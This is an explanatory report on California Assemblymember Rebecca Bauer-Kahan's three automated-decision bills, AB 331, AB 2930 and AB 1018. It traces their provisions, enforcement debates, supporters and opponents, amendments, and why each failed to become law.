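# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's automated-decision bills in California: AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018

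## What the bills set out to regulate, and the first attempt, AB 331 (2023)

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda in the California State Assembly, carried three bills between 2023 and 2026 to regulate software that makes or shapes decisions about people's jobs, housing, health care, credit and public benefits. The bills were Assembly Bill (AB) 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018, and none became law.

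Such software is usually called an automated decision system. It takes in data about a person and produces a simple output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgment, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The consequences are often minor, but they can be serious. Jith Meganathan, who wrote the same committee's analysis of the first bill, *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), gave a Michigan case as a warning. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan ran a privately built program, with minimal oversight by state employees, that wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Fewer than 8 percent of the charges were upheld on appeal, and many of the accused paid heavy fines, went bankrupt or lost their homes.

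California law already banned discrimination, whether by people or by software. The Unruh Civil Rights Act covers business establishments, and the Fair Employment and Housing Act covers work and housing. Neither law required companies to test their software for bias before using it, or to tell job applicants that software had sorted them. At the first hearing, Assemblymember Bill Essayli, a Republican, asked what a new law would add. Bauer-Kahan answered that people can sue only once they know something has happened to them, and that she wanted companies to look for bias beforehand (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2023, transcript).

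Bauer-Kahan took her framework from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in October 2022. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. Her bill took up all of them except data privacy, on which California already had extensive laws. The bill also had a state precedent in Assemblymember Ed Chau's AB 13 (2021), which would have required companies selling high-risk systems to state agencies to submit impact assessments. Capitol Weekly reported in *AB 331* that opponents called the assessments too broad and warned that they would slow purchasing. Legislators eventually replaced the contents of AB 13 with an unrelated measure.

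A bill in the California Legislature can fail without losing a vote. The Legislature works in two-year sessions, and a bill must clear policy committees, an appropriations committee and the floor in one house before the other house takes it up. Bills above a certain cost go onto the appropriations committee's suspense file, which the committee clears in one sitting, usually without giving reasons. Each bill then moves to the floor, often with amendments that lower its cost, or stays in committee, according to RCRC, an association of rural California counties. Some held bills can return the next year, but they must pass their first house by the end of January. A bill that reaches the floor can also be placed on the inactive file, which takes it off the agenda without a vote until someone revives it or the session ends.

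### What AB 331 would have required

When Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 331 on January 30, 2023, it only stated an intent to pass an "Artificial Intelligence Act". Amendments in March added the substantive provisions, and amendments in April changed who could enforce them. Her later bills reused much of AB 331's vocabulary, and bills in Colorado and Connecticut were modeled on it.

The last version of the bill, the California Legislature's *AB-331 Automated decision tools* (2023), is dated April 19 and divides responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer designs, codes or produces a system, or substantially modifies one so that it can make consequential decisions. A deployer uses the system to make those decisions. Either can be a person, a company, or a state or local government agency, and an employer that builds its own hiring software is both.

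The bill covered only systems that used artificial intelligence and had been specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make a consequential decision or be "a controlling factor" in making one. It did not define "controlling factor". Meganathan took the phrase to mean that a significantly different output would have reversed the decision. Under this reading, a system that produces credit scores is covered if the score can outweigh everything else in a home-loan application. The test is harder to apply when a manager reads a ranking alongside interview notes and nobody can say afterwards which of them determined the choice.

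A consequential decision was one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's life in any of eleven areas:

- employment, including pay, promotion, hiring, firing and the automated allocation of tasks (a program that sets fast-food workers' shifts would probably qualify, Meganathan thought)
- education, including admissions, financial aid and software that detects cheating
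- housing and lodging
- essential utilities, including internet access and transportation
- family planning, adoption and child-protection assessments
- health care and health insurance
- financial services
- criminal justice, including pretrial risk assessments, sentencing and parole
- legal services, including private arbitration
- voting
- access to benefits or services, and the assignment of penalties

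AB 331 would have required a system's developer and its deployer each to complete an impact assessment of it by January 1, 2025, and every year after that. Both assessments would have had to describe the system's purpose, its outputs and how they are used in decisions, the kinds of personal data it processes, and how a person uses or monitors it. They would also have had to analyze potential adverse impacts by sex, race, color, ethnicity, religion, age, national origin, limited English proficiency, disability, veteran status and genetic information. The developer would have had to describe what it had done to reduce the risks of discrimination it knew about. The deployer would have had to describe its own safeguards, how it had checked or would check that the system was valid or relevant, and whether its use departed from what the developer intended. If an update changed the system's use,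 key functions or expected outcomes, a new assessment would have been required as soon as feasible. The bill prescribed no statistical method and no threshold at which a disparity becomes unacceptable, so two companies could have met the same requirement with analyses of very different rigor.

So that the deployer could do its part, the developer had to give it documentation of the system's known limitations, the type of data used to build it and how it was evaluated before sale, except for trade secrets. Both parties also had to run a governance program, an ongoing set of safeguards against discrimination suited to their size and resources. At least one employee had to oversee the program and have the authority to tell the employer that a system broke the law. The employer then had to look into the complaint promptly. Each party also had to publish a summary of the systems it used or supplied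 and how it managed their risks.

The bill required deployers to tell people, at or before the time of use, that a system was making or controlling a decision about them. The notice had to say what the system was for, explain in plain language how it worked, and name a contact. People could ask for a different process only if the decision rested solely on the system's output, and the deployer had to agree only if an alternative was technically feasible. A job candidate might therefore have had no right to opt out if a recruiter glanced at the system's score before rejecting them.

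The bill exempted deployers with fewer than 25 employees from the assessments and the governance program, unless their system had affected more than 999 people in the previous year. These deployers still had to give notice and offer the opt-out. The bill had no exemption for small developers.

AB 331 would have addressed the Michigan case only in part. A state agency running such a program would have been a deployer, and a fraud penalty would have been a consequential decision. The agency would have had to tell claimants about the program and describe how it had checked the program's validity. But the bill forbade only algorithmic discrimination, defined as unjustified different treatment or impacts based on a protected trait. Software that wrongly accuses people of every background at the same rate does not meet that definition, so its victims could not have sued under AB 331.

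### Enforcement and the argument over private lawsuits

The April 19 text had three routes of enforcement.

| Who acts | Against whom | Over what | Remedy | Right to cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Department | Developers and deployers | Failure to submit an assessment within 60 days of completing it | Fine of up to $10,000 per violation | None |
| Attorney General and local public attorneys | Developers and deployers | Any violation | Court order, declaration of rights, legal fees | 45 days, for court orders only |
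| A private person, from 2026 | Deployers | Discrimination that caused that person actual harm | Damages, declaration of rights, legal fees | None |

Under AB 331, each day of using a system without a submitted assessment would have counted as a separate violation, and the department could have asked for a fine of up to $10,000 for each. A landlord who screened tenants with such a system for 30 days would have faced up to $300,000 in fines. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the state's privacy law capped its fines at $2,500, or $7,500 for an intentional violation.

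The private right of action, an individual's right to sue, had been far wider a few days earlier. Under the April 13 version, the California Legislature's *Automated decision tools* (2023), anyone could sue a developer or a deployer over any breach, and the 45-day cure applied to those private suits. Manuela Boucher-de la Cadena, the analyst for the Assembly Judiciary Committee, called that "arguably unduly expansive" in an analysis that CalMatters' *AB 331* (2023) reproduces. A private person would be unlikely to know that a company had failed to file its paperwork, and might never have dealt with the company. Bauer-Kahan therefore left paperwork violations to public attorneys and limited private suits to discrimination. Plaintiffs now had to prove actual harm, which was meant to exclude people who try a system only to show that it discriminates. The same round of amendments removed a clause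 that would have barred cities and counties from making their own rules on assessments.

Boucher-de la Cadena defended what was left of AB 331 with an example. Juan Soto and John Smith submit nearly identical résumés. If an employer rejects Soto because of his name, he may already have a case under existing law. If a screening program rejects him first, the employer might blame the program, and AB 331 would have closed that loophole. The reasoning is sound about liability, but a real applicant would have trouble proving discrimination, because he does not see the other man's résumé and the assessment that might reveal a pattern would have gone to the Civil Rights Department.

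Business groups wanted private suits removed from the bill entirely. Jaime Huff of the Civil Justice Association of California, which speaks for businesses on lawsuits and liability, told Capitol Weekly that enforcement by the attorney general would be fine because nobody makes a living from it. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, replied that industry often gets private suits removed from bills and that without strong enforcement a bill is "just a lot of pretty words". The doubts among legislators came from Republicans. Essayli thought existing law already covered the cases Bauer-Kahan described, and Joe Patterson thought the technology was too new for this kind of liability.

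Their disagreement is partly about how much public enforcers can do. Huff's position works if the attorney general and local prosecutors have enough staff to find and pursue individual cases of discrimination. Tsukayama assumes that they will leave many victims without a remedy. Neither offered figures. By the end of April, the difference also mattered less in practice, because the last version of the bill limited private suits to harm that civil-rights law already largely covered.

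### Supporters and opponents

The bill had no outside sponsor. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an organization that often drafts a measure and lobbies for it. Five groups registered support: the California-Hawaii conference of the NAACP, Oakland Privacy, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Israeli-American Civic Action Network, and the Santa Monica Democratic Club. No labor union registered support, and the California Nurses Association filed a letter of concern.

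The NAACP conference relied on a study in *Science* of an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm treated past spending on health care as a measure of need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it rated them healthier than equally sick white patients, and they missed out on care. This is good evidence for the testing duty in particular, because no single patient could have spotted the error, which researchers found only by comparing groups.

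Bauer-Kahan's evidence on how widely companies used such systems was weaker. She told the committee that half of companies were making consequential decisions with them, but the number came from a McKinsey survey, which Meganathan had cited, that counted organizations using artificial intelligence for any purpose.

Meganathan counted nineteen trade associations in opposition, led by the Chamber of Commerce. Eighteen of them signed a letter dated April 4, the Computer & Communications Industry Association's (CCIA's) *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023). The signatories included CCIA, associations of bankers, grocers and retailers, and the technology groups TechNet and NetChoice. The California Apartment Association opposed the bill separately. The letter supported the bill's aim of reducing bias but objected to nearly everything else in it.

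One complaint was that the bill was too broad. The signatories asked whether a small business makes a consequential decision when it checks its calendar software before offering someone an appointment. Carl Szabo of NetChoice later said that the definition of artificial intelligence could include an Excel spreadsheet. The definition was indeed broad, covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by humans. But the duties applied only to systems that someone had specifically built and marketed, or modified, for consequential decisions, which excluded ordinary calendars and spreadsheets.

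The emergency room was a better example, because a hospital using software to decide the order of treatment would have had to stop and notify patients whose lives were at risk. Meganathan suggested an exception, but the April 19 text still had none. The letter was less convincing in objecting that patients could also opt out, since that right applied only to decisions made without human judgment. The same limit weakens the Apartment Association's objection that owners would have no objective way to judge tenants who opted out of credit and eviction reports. An owner who personally weighed those reports would not have had to offer an alternative.

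The signatories objected that both deployers and developers had to analyze adverse impacts in their assessments, though a deployer may not understand how a system works inside and a developer may not know how its customers use it. They wanted the assessments exempted from public-records requests, fearing that candid ones would become "litigation bait". They also called the right to cure "illusory". It did not apply to damages or fines, and a company had to declare in writing that no further violations would occur. The April 19 amendments put that declaration under penalty of perjury, which made it harder to give. Finally, the California Privacy Protection Agency and the Civil Rights Council were already drafting rules on automated decisions, and the bill did not specify how the three sets of duties would fit together.

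Bauer-Kahan replied mainly that the assessment itself gave businesses a way to cure problems. She expected most systems to discriminate at first, and the assessment was meant to catch and fix that before anyone was harmed. She also said that some companies already did such assessments and were helping her staff learn how, and that she was still discussing a longer period in which businesses could avoid liability by correcting problems themselves. Both policy committees passed the bill 8–3, on April 11 and April 18.

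### The hold of May 18, 2023

The Assembly Appropriations Committee then reported, in an analysis that CalMatters also reproduces, that the Civil Rights Department expected to spend $17 million to $20 million a year on 45 to 60 permanent employees to receive assessments and collect fines. The department had no reliable count of how many companies would file, and the committee called the figures "somewhat speculative". Fines would have brought in an unknown but probably significant sum. Five trials a year under the perjury clause, each taking two court days at $8,000 a day, would have cost another $80,000.

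On May 17 the committee placed AB 331 on its suspense file. The next morning its chair, Chris Holden, went through a list of 755 bills, saying a few words about each. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2023), shows that he covered AB 331 in a single phrase, with no discussion, and gave no reason. The official record lists the bill as "held under submission".

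California then faced a $32 billion budget deficit, Bloomberg Law reporter Titus Wu wrote in *California's Work on AI Laws Stalls Amid Fiscal, Tech Concerns*. Bauer-Kahan told him that the deficit was why the bill failed and that it would have passed in a better year. Technology lobbyists attributed the failure to problems with the bill itself. Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group said some lawmakers shared the industry's doubts about whether companies could comply.

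The committee's record doesn't show which explanation is right. The failure of SB 313 in the same year gives the budget explanation some support. That bill would have created a state office for artificial intelligence and set rules only for state agencies, and its author, Senator Bill Dodd, also pointed to the expense. The lobbyists' account could still be true, because a costly bill that nineteen trade associations oppose is easy for a committee to hold.

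AB 331 formally died on January 31, 2024, the constitutional deadline for it to pass its first house. Bauer-Kahan had already told Wu that she would bring the idea back, probably with changes, and that she was looking for a way to enforce it that would cost the Civil Rights Department less.

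## The second attempt, AB 2930 (2024): cut back to employment, then shelved

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 on February 15, 2024, two weeks after AB 331 formally died. The new bill covered the same areas of life and kept the annual impact assessments, the governance programs, the notices and the narrow opt-out for decisions based solely on a system's output. The main change was who could enforce it.

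Under the introduced text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), individuals could no longer sue. Only the Attorney General and local public attorneys could take a company to court, where a judge could impose a civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation involving algorithmic discrimination. Companies still had 45 days to cure a violation, but this again protected them only from injunctions.

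The bill also dropped the duty to file every assessment with the Civil Rights Department. Instead, the department would request the ones it wanted, and a company that did not hand one over within seven days faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each day it used the system. This partly met Bauer-Kahan's aim of cheaper enforcement, since receiving thousands of filings accounted for much of AB 331's cost. But the Assembly privacy committee's analysis pointed out that the department could not pass assessments on to prosecutors, so it was unclear how prosecutors would prove discrimination.

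### Workday and the "controlling factor"

Two large companies, Workday and Microsoft, backed AB 2930 at the start. Workday, which sells personnel software that employers use to screen job applicants, had also supported the earlier proposal; Microsoft was a new backer. In Bauer-Kahan's press release, Workday's Chandler Morse said of the bill that the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

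*How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, published by the news site The Record in March 2024, described a confidential model bill that Workday had shared with state lawmakers. Bills introduced that winter in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington closely resembled central parts of it. The clearest match was the clause limiting the rules to systems built to be a "controlling factor" in a decision.

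Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". An employer could say that a manager always had the last word, and no independent auditor would check. Workday replied that the law should distinguish systems that control a decision from those that inform a person who stays accountable for it. The company had a direct interest in that distinction because Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was suing it over more than 100 job rejections that he blamed on its software. Workday called the suit meritless.

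The match does not prove that Workday wrote the clause. AB 331 had used nearly the same words in April 2023, so the copying could have gone in either direction. But the suspicion has lasted. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a guide from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), lists the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation to watch for.

Worker, consumer and civil-rights groups took a "support, if amended" position in a letter of April 3, Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). The privacy committee recorded the demands of a coalition that included the union SEIU California. It wanted:

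- a definition that employers could not escape by having someone rubber-stamp the output
- fuller notices and explanations
- independent auditors
- stronger remedies
- the removal of worker management from the bill, because the harms of software at work go beyond discrimination

Bauer-Kahan met some of these demands in amendments printed on April 22. They replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor", which later versions defined as any element capable of altering the outcome. A recruiter's glance at a score before rejecting someone would no longer exempt the system. The amendments also let the Civil Rights Department sue and share assessments with prosecutors, which closed the gap the committee had found. They barred developers from supplying discriminatory systems and required companies to keep assessments for five years instead of two. They did not include the auditors or the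 carve-out for worker management.

Workday later downgraded its position from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of changes to the bill, according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*. A plausible reason is that the bill dropped "controlling factor", a distinction Workday had defended in public.

The bill passed three Assembly committees and then the full Assembly. Plural Policy's *AB 2930* (2024) lists votes of 8–3 in the privacy committee on April 16, 9–2 in the Judiciary Committee on April 23, and 11–4 on May 16 in the Appropriations Committee, which had held AB 331 a year earlier. The floor vote on May 21 was 50–14.

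### The relatives in Connecticut and Colorado

By then a related bill, Colorado's SB 24-205, had become law. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls AB 331 the common ancestor of AB 2930, Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 and the Colorado law (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*). The three later bills all divided duties between developers and deployers, and required impact assessments and safeguards against algorithmic discrimination.

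Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduced the Colorado bill on April 10 and modeled it on Connecticut's, LexBlog reported that spring. Senator James Maroney, who wrote the Connecticut bill, also ran a working group of legislators from several states and told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from Workday's draft rather than Bauer-Kahan's.

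Connecticut's Senate passed its bill on April 24, but the bill never became law. Colorado's governor signed SB 24-205 on May 17, making Colorado the first state with a comprehensive law of this kind. The law required anyone who built or used a covered system to take reasonable care that it did not discriminate against consumers. AB 2930 had no general standard of care and relied on specific duties and prohibitions. Colorado enacted its law in only a few weeks, while the California bill it was modeled on had been in the Legislature for more than a year. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

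### The June rewrite

The bill changed most in the Senate. By June 3, it let a deployer skip the assessment required before first use if the developer had done one and supplied the required documentation, and if the deployer used the system as intended without modifying it. It also gave state agencies until 2031 to comply fully, on a schedule starting with the riskiest systems.

The June 24 amendments, marked up in LegiScan's copy, went further, and several were concessions to business. The definition of algorithmic discrimination now required "unlawful" discrimination instead of "unjustified" treatment or impacts. The exemption for small deployers now applied to those with fewer than 55 employees, up from fewer than 25, but still did not cover widely used systems. Assessments given to the state became entirely exempt from public-records requests, when previously only trade secrets had been.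 The exemption for cybersecurity technology grew to include software that detects fraud or "any illegal activity".

Other changes favored the people being judged. A deployer would have had to tell them beforehand which personal characteristics the system measured and how, and afterwards explain the main factors in the decision and let them correct wrong data. The new text also no longer required that a system be specifically developed or modified for consequential decisions, so a general-purpose chatbot that an employer used to rank résumés would have counted.

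The central prohibition also changed. Earlier versions forbade the use of a system that resulted in discrimination. Under the June version, a deployer whose own assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination could not use the system until it reduced that risk. This could stop a biased system before it hurt anyone, but it gave companies a reason not to assess their systems thoroughly, and the bill still required no outside auditor. A deployer that had relied on its vendor's assessment would have had no finding of its own to act on.

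Consumer Reports moved to full support, citing the definition of "substantial factor", the notices, the explanations and the new prohibition. By the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on July 2, thirteen groups supported the bill, including Legal Aid at Work, the Greenlining Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the California Employment Lawyers Association and one union local, which represents musicians. The California Nurses Association still wanted the bill to exclude everything after hiring. SEIU California, Microsoft, Workday and the Chamber of Commerce were not listed as supporters or opponents.

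The committee's analysis lists 26 opponents. Most were associations of insurers, banks, lenders, hospitals and doctors, who argued that other laws already regulated their industries and asked for exemptions. Four companies opposed the bill under their own names: Google, Verizon, and the health systems Kaiser Permanente and Sutter Health. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU California Action, were also opposed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had argued in April that no single set of standards could suit so many kinds of decision. The analysis does not give ACLU California Action's reasons.

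Google argued that whatever is illegal without artificial intelligence should be illegal with it, and that a separate concept of algorithmic discrimination would hold software to a different standard from human decision-makers. The switch to "unlawful" met the main part of this objection. Google also wanted to replace "contributes to" with "results in", but Bauer-Kahan kept the original wording, which made it easier to hold a company responsible when its software was one of several causes.

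The committee passed the bill 9–2. Its July 3 amendments copied one protection from Colorado's law, requiring a company that withheld information as a trade secret to say so and give its grounds. The analysis had also suggested copying Colorado's rule that the cybersecurity exemption did not apply when such technology made consequential decisions, but AB 2930 never included that limit. The limit mattered for cases like Michigan's, where the software was designed to detect fraud.

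### The privacy agency's reservations

The June amendments had put the California Privacy Protection Agency in charge of requesting assessments, fining companies that withheld them and scheduling compliance by state agencies. The agency was then drafting its own rules on automated decisions and risk assessments for businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue. On July 11 its deputy director for policy, Maureen Mahoney, wrote to its board about the overlap between the bill and the draft rules, which both required assessments, notices and opt-outs (Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*). A business subject to both would face two similar sets of duties, which Mahoney expected to cause "a great deal of confusion" and to diverge further with each later amendment.

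Trade associations had also complained of overlapping regulation, but they wanted less regulation. Mahoney recommended that the board support the bill if Bauer-Kahan strengthened it. The changes would let the agency enforce the substantive duties and, if it chose, write rules under parts of the bill. They would also let people opt out whenever a system played a substantial role, and narrow the exemptions for cybersecurity and public records. To reduce duplication, an assessment done under another law would count under the bill if it met the same requirements. Staff had already sent Bauer-Kahan most of these ideas, and she had asked for more time to consider them.

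### The cut of August 15

The Senate Appropriations Committee put AB 2930 on its suspense file on August 5 and released it ten days later on a 4–2 vote, with amendments that removed most of its scope. The marked-up text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024), strikes out education, housing, utilities, family planning, health care, financial services, criminal justice, legal services and voting. The amended bill covered only hiring, firing, pay, promotion and the automated allocation of tasks.

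The committee also removed government agencies from the bill, along with the privacy agency's role and the right of the Attorney General and local prosecutors to sue. An agency like Michigan's unemployment office would have had no duties under the bill. The last version, dated August 28 and available as AGORA's *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)* (2024), left the Civil Rights Department as the only enforcer.

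| | February 15 | July 3 | August 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Employment, housing, health care, credit and many others | The same | Employment |
| Part the system plays | Makes the decision or is a "controlling factor" | Makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" | The same as in July |
| Public agencies as deployers | State and local | Local, with state agencies phased in by 2031 | None |
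| Small deployers exempt from assessments | Fewer than 25 employees | Fewer than 55 | Fewer than 55 |
| Who could sue | Attorney General and local public attorneys | The same, plus the Civil Rights Department | Civil Rights Department |
| Penalty for discrimination | $25,000 per violation | The same | The same |
| Fine for withholding an assessment | Up to $10,000 a day | Up to $10,000 a day | None |
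| Opt-out | Only from fully automated decisions, if feasible | The same | The same |

The bill may have been narrowed to make it cheaper, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Zweifel-Keegan. The cuts fit this explanation, since state agencies would no longer have had to comply and the privacy agency would have had no new work. The cuts also gave banks, insurers and hospitals much of what they had asked for. The bill would still have covered them as employers, but no longer when they made decisions about borrowers, policyholders or patients.

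The bill now covered only employment, where Bauer-Kahan needed it least, because the Civil Rights Department's rulemaking council and the privacy agency were already writing rules that would cover automated hiring and management. The department had no comparable rules on the way for tenants or patients. The employment version would still have added requirements, notably the assessments and the explanation after each decision, but a single department would have had to enforce it for the whole state.

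The August 28 amendments mostly changed definitions. They replaced "tool" with "system", excluded things like spam filters, calculators and databases, and added a statement that the bill did not reduce workers' rights under other laws or union contracts. The Senate voted 31–9 to suspend one of the Legislature's joint rules so that it could take up the amendments so late.

### The last night of the session

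On August 31, the last day of the two-year session, the Senate moved AB 2930 to the inactive file at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg, chair of the Judiciary Committee, and the bill died when the session ended. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) puts the move about 15 minutes before adjournment.

Bauer-Kahan said that she decided to stop the bill. "While we had the votes for passage, getting the policy right is priority one," she told Pluribus News in *The ups and downs of California's tech regulation push*. She promised a stronger bill the next year that would cover "all necessary spaces". It was in her interest to say that she had the votes, and there is no roll call on passage to check the claim against. The 31–9 vote three days earlier offers some support, though senators often let a bill proceed that they would not vote to pass.

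Bauer-Kahan gave the bill's content as her reason for shelving it, though a missed deadline would have been less awkward to admit. Lack of time is another possible explanation, but it would not explain why she gave that reason. After the August 28 amendments, the Senate had three days to pass the bill, and the Assembly had to agree to the changes in the same period.

CalMatters, in an article KQED carried, wrote that the bill was "gutted and then shelved" and put more weight on industry pressure. It reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the technology companies lobbying against the bill, and that nearly 100 companies from other industries opposed it, including Blue Shield of California, Pfizer and the dating-app company Bumble. Microsoft's inclusion is odd because it had praised the bill in April. It may have turned against the amended version, as Workday partly did.

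Lobbying and Bauer-Kahan's withdrawal of the bill can both explain its failure, because they apply to different stages. If industry pressure decided anything, it most likely did so in the Appropriations Committee, where the bill lost its coverage of housing, health care and credit. By August 31, the companies that had fought hardest over those areas had little left to defeat, and Bauer-Kahan had the strongest reason to stop the bill.

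## The third attempt, AB 1018 in 2025: union sponsors, more than 70 opponents and a pause

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018 on February 20, 2025, less than six months after she shelved AB 2930. AB 2930 had been narrowed to employment. The new bill restored housing, education, health care, credit, criminal justice and public benefits, and added insurance other than health insurance and places of public accommodation, such as shops and restaurants. Government agencies again had duties as deployers.

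AB 331 had no sponsor, and two software companies had initially welcomed AB 2930. AB 1018 had two formal sponsors: SEIU California, which had pressed for stronger terms in 2024, and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group that works on the technology industry's effects on housing and work.

### What the new text required

AB 2930 had asked companies to assess the risk of "algorithmic discrimination", which by the end meant unlawful discrimination. That amounted to asking a company for a legal opinion about its own product, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision systems* (2025). AB 1018 asked for facts instead. At least once a year, for each use it intended, a developer had to record:

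- how accurate and reliable it expected the system to be
- whether it meant the system to treat protected groups differently, and whether that was necessary
- whether the system was likely to affect such groups differently, and whether the developer had considered alternatives
- what it had done to reduce the risk of effects it had not foreseen

The bill left existing civil-rights law to determine which differences were illegal, and the assessments could serve as evidence in civil-rights cases. It therefore dropped AB 2930's rule that a deployer must stop using a system once its own assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination. But AB 1018's accuracy requirement covered failures that harm everyone alike, which the earlier bills had mostly not addressed. The company that built Michigan's fraud program would have had to record the program's expected accuracy, and the people accused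 of fraud could have appealed to the agency.

AB 1018 also broadened the test for which systems counted. The April 10 text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025) covers any system "designed or used to make or facilitate" a consequential decision, while AB 2930 had required the system to be a "substantial factor" in the decision.

From 2027, AB 1018 would have required deployers to notify people before a decision. The notice had to name the system and its developer, list the personal characteristics the system measured, describe its output and disclose whether a human would review the result. People could then opt out. The earlier bills had limited that right to decisions based solely on a system's output, but AB 1018 extended it to any covered system, with exceptions for medical emergencies and financial institutions. The deployer had to give the person an explanation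 within five days of the decision. The person had 30 days to correct wrong data or appeal, and if the deployer found that the outcome should have been different, it had another 30 days to fix it.

AB 1018 also introduced the outside auditors that unions and consumer groups had failed to get into AB 2930. An auditor had to check that each developer had done its assessment properly. Deployers whose systems affected 6,000 or more people in three years needed a different audit, which compared the system's actual results with the developer's expectations. To show why actual results matter, the committee cited a sepsis-prediction tool used in hundreds of American hospitals. The tool had performed well in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

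Under AB 1018, the Attorney General, local public attorneys, the Civil Rights Department and, for workplace decisions, the Labor Commissioner could sue for penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. That maximum applied to any violation, including a defective notice, whereas AB 2930 had reserved it for discrimination. AB 1018 had no private right of action and no right to cure.

### What changed, and when

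The main steps, from the history in Plural Policy's *AB 1018* and the committee analyses, were these:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| April 22 and 29 | Assembly privacy committee passes the bill 9–3, Judiciary Committee 8–3 |
| May 23 | Assembly Appropriations Committee releases it from the suspense file, 10–3 |
| June 2 | Assembly passes it 50–16 |
| July 15 | Senate Judiciary Committee passes it 11–2, on condition of amendments |
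| July 17 | Amendments remove the opt-out and deployers' audits, and put off developers' audits to 2030 |
| August 29 | Senate Appropriations Committee passes it 5–2 without amendments |
| September 5 | Amendments exempt generative AI, shorten record-keeping and guide courts on penalties |
| September 13 | Senate moves it to the inactive file |

Bauer-Kahan made her largest concessions in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The July 3 text still had the opt-out. The committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025), written for the July 15 hearing, records that she had agreed to remove it after a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called it unworkable. She postponed the developers' audits so that a market for auditors could form, and gave up the deployers' audits "despite the benefits of having this layer of oversight". She also agreed to shorten the list of local prosecutors who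 could sue, and exempted developers regulated by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act from the developer duties when their systems made decisions about financial services.

The coalition's letter of August 13, CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), confirms that the July 17 text contained these changes and no longer included local prosecutors. The coalition also accuses Bauer-Kahan of only partly keeping a promise to replace personal notices before a decision with a general one, since the amendment merely allowed an automatic reply to deliver the notice.

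Losing the deployers' audits weakened the bill more than the delay did. The remaining audit would only have checked whether a developer had followed the assessment rules. No outsider would have had to measure how a system performed on the people it was used to judge, unless a deployer had taken on a developer's duties, for example by substantially modifying a system and using it on more than 6,000 people.

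The September 5 amendments were smaller. They shortened the time developers had to keep records, which in the original text was as long as a system was on offer plus ten years. They also listed circumstances for courts to weigh when setting a penalty, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025). By then the bill required developers to give deployers only a high-level summary of an assessment, rather than the results themselves as in the April text, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1018*.

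The exemption for generative AI, software that produces text or images, could have mattered more, depending on its wording. The 2026 text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), exempts generative systems only if they are not intended or advertised for profiling people in consequential decisions. If the September text had the same limit, the bill would still have covered a résumé-screening product built on a language model. It might not have covered a general-purpose chatbot that an employer chose to use for ranking résumés, although AB 2930 had.

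### The objections

By September 8, the Senate listed 57 supporters and more than 80 opponents, a few of them apparent duplicates. CalMatters put the opponents at more than 70. The bill now had firm support from labor, including the California Federation of Labor Unions and unions of firefighters, teachers, school employees and grocery workers. Los Angeles County, the University of California, the state's election officials and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the courts, had joined banks, insurers, hospitals and technology associations in opposing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU California Action, which had opposed AB 2930, were listed on neither side.

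The sponsors' letter supports testing and disclosure in general terms. Most of the detailed replies to opponents come from the Assembly privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, so they are not neutral.

CalChamber and its allies objected most to the bill's scope. They argued that the words "assist" and "facilitate" would cover tools that merely inform a person, such as appointment calendars, job-search pages and software that routes calls in a medical center. They wanted the bill to cover only systems that replace human judgment completely. The committee conceded that the definitions arguably included low-risk technologies, but noted that they largely matched those in related bills and that "assist or replace" was already in state law.

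The coalition's proposed fix would have recreated the loophole that Matt Scherer criticized in 2024. The calendar example, carried over from 2023, was still weak, but the State Water Board also thought the definition might include Excel workbooks. The late amendments partly addressed this complaint by clarifying, according to CalMatters, that the bill was about evaluating people and making predictions or recommendations about them.

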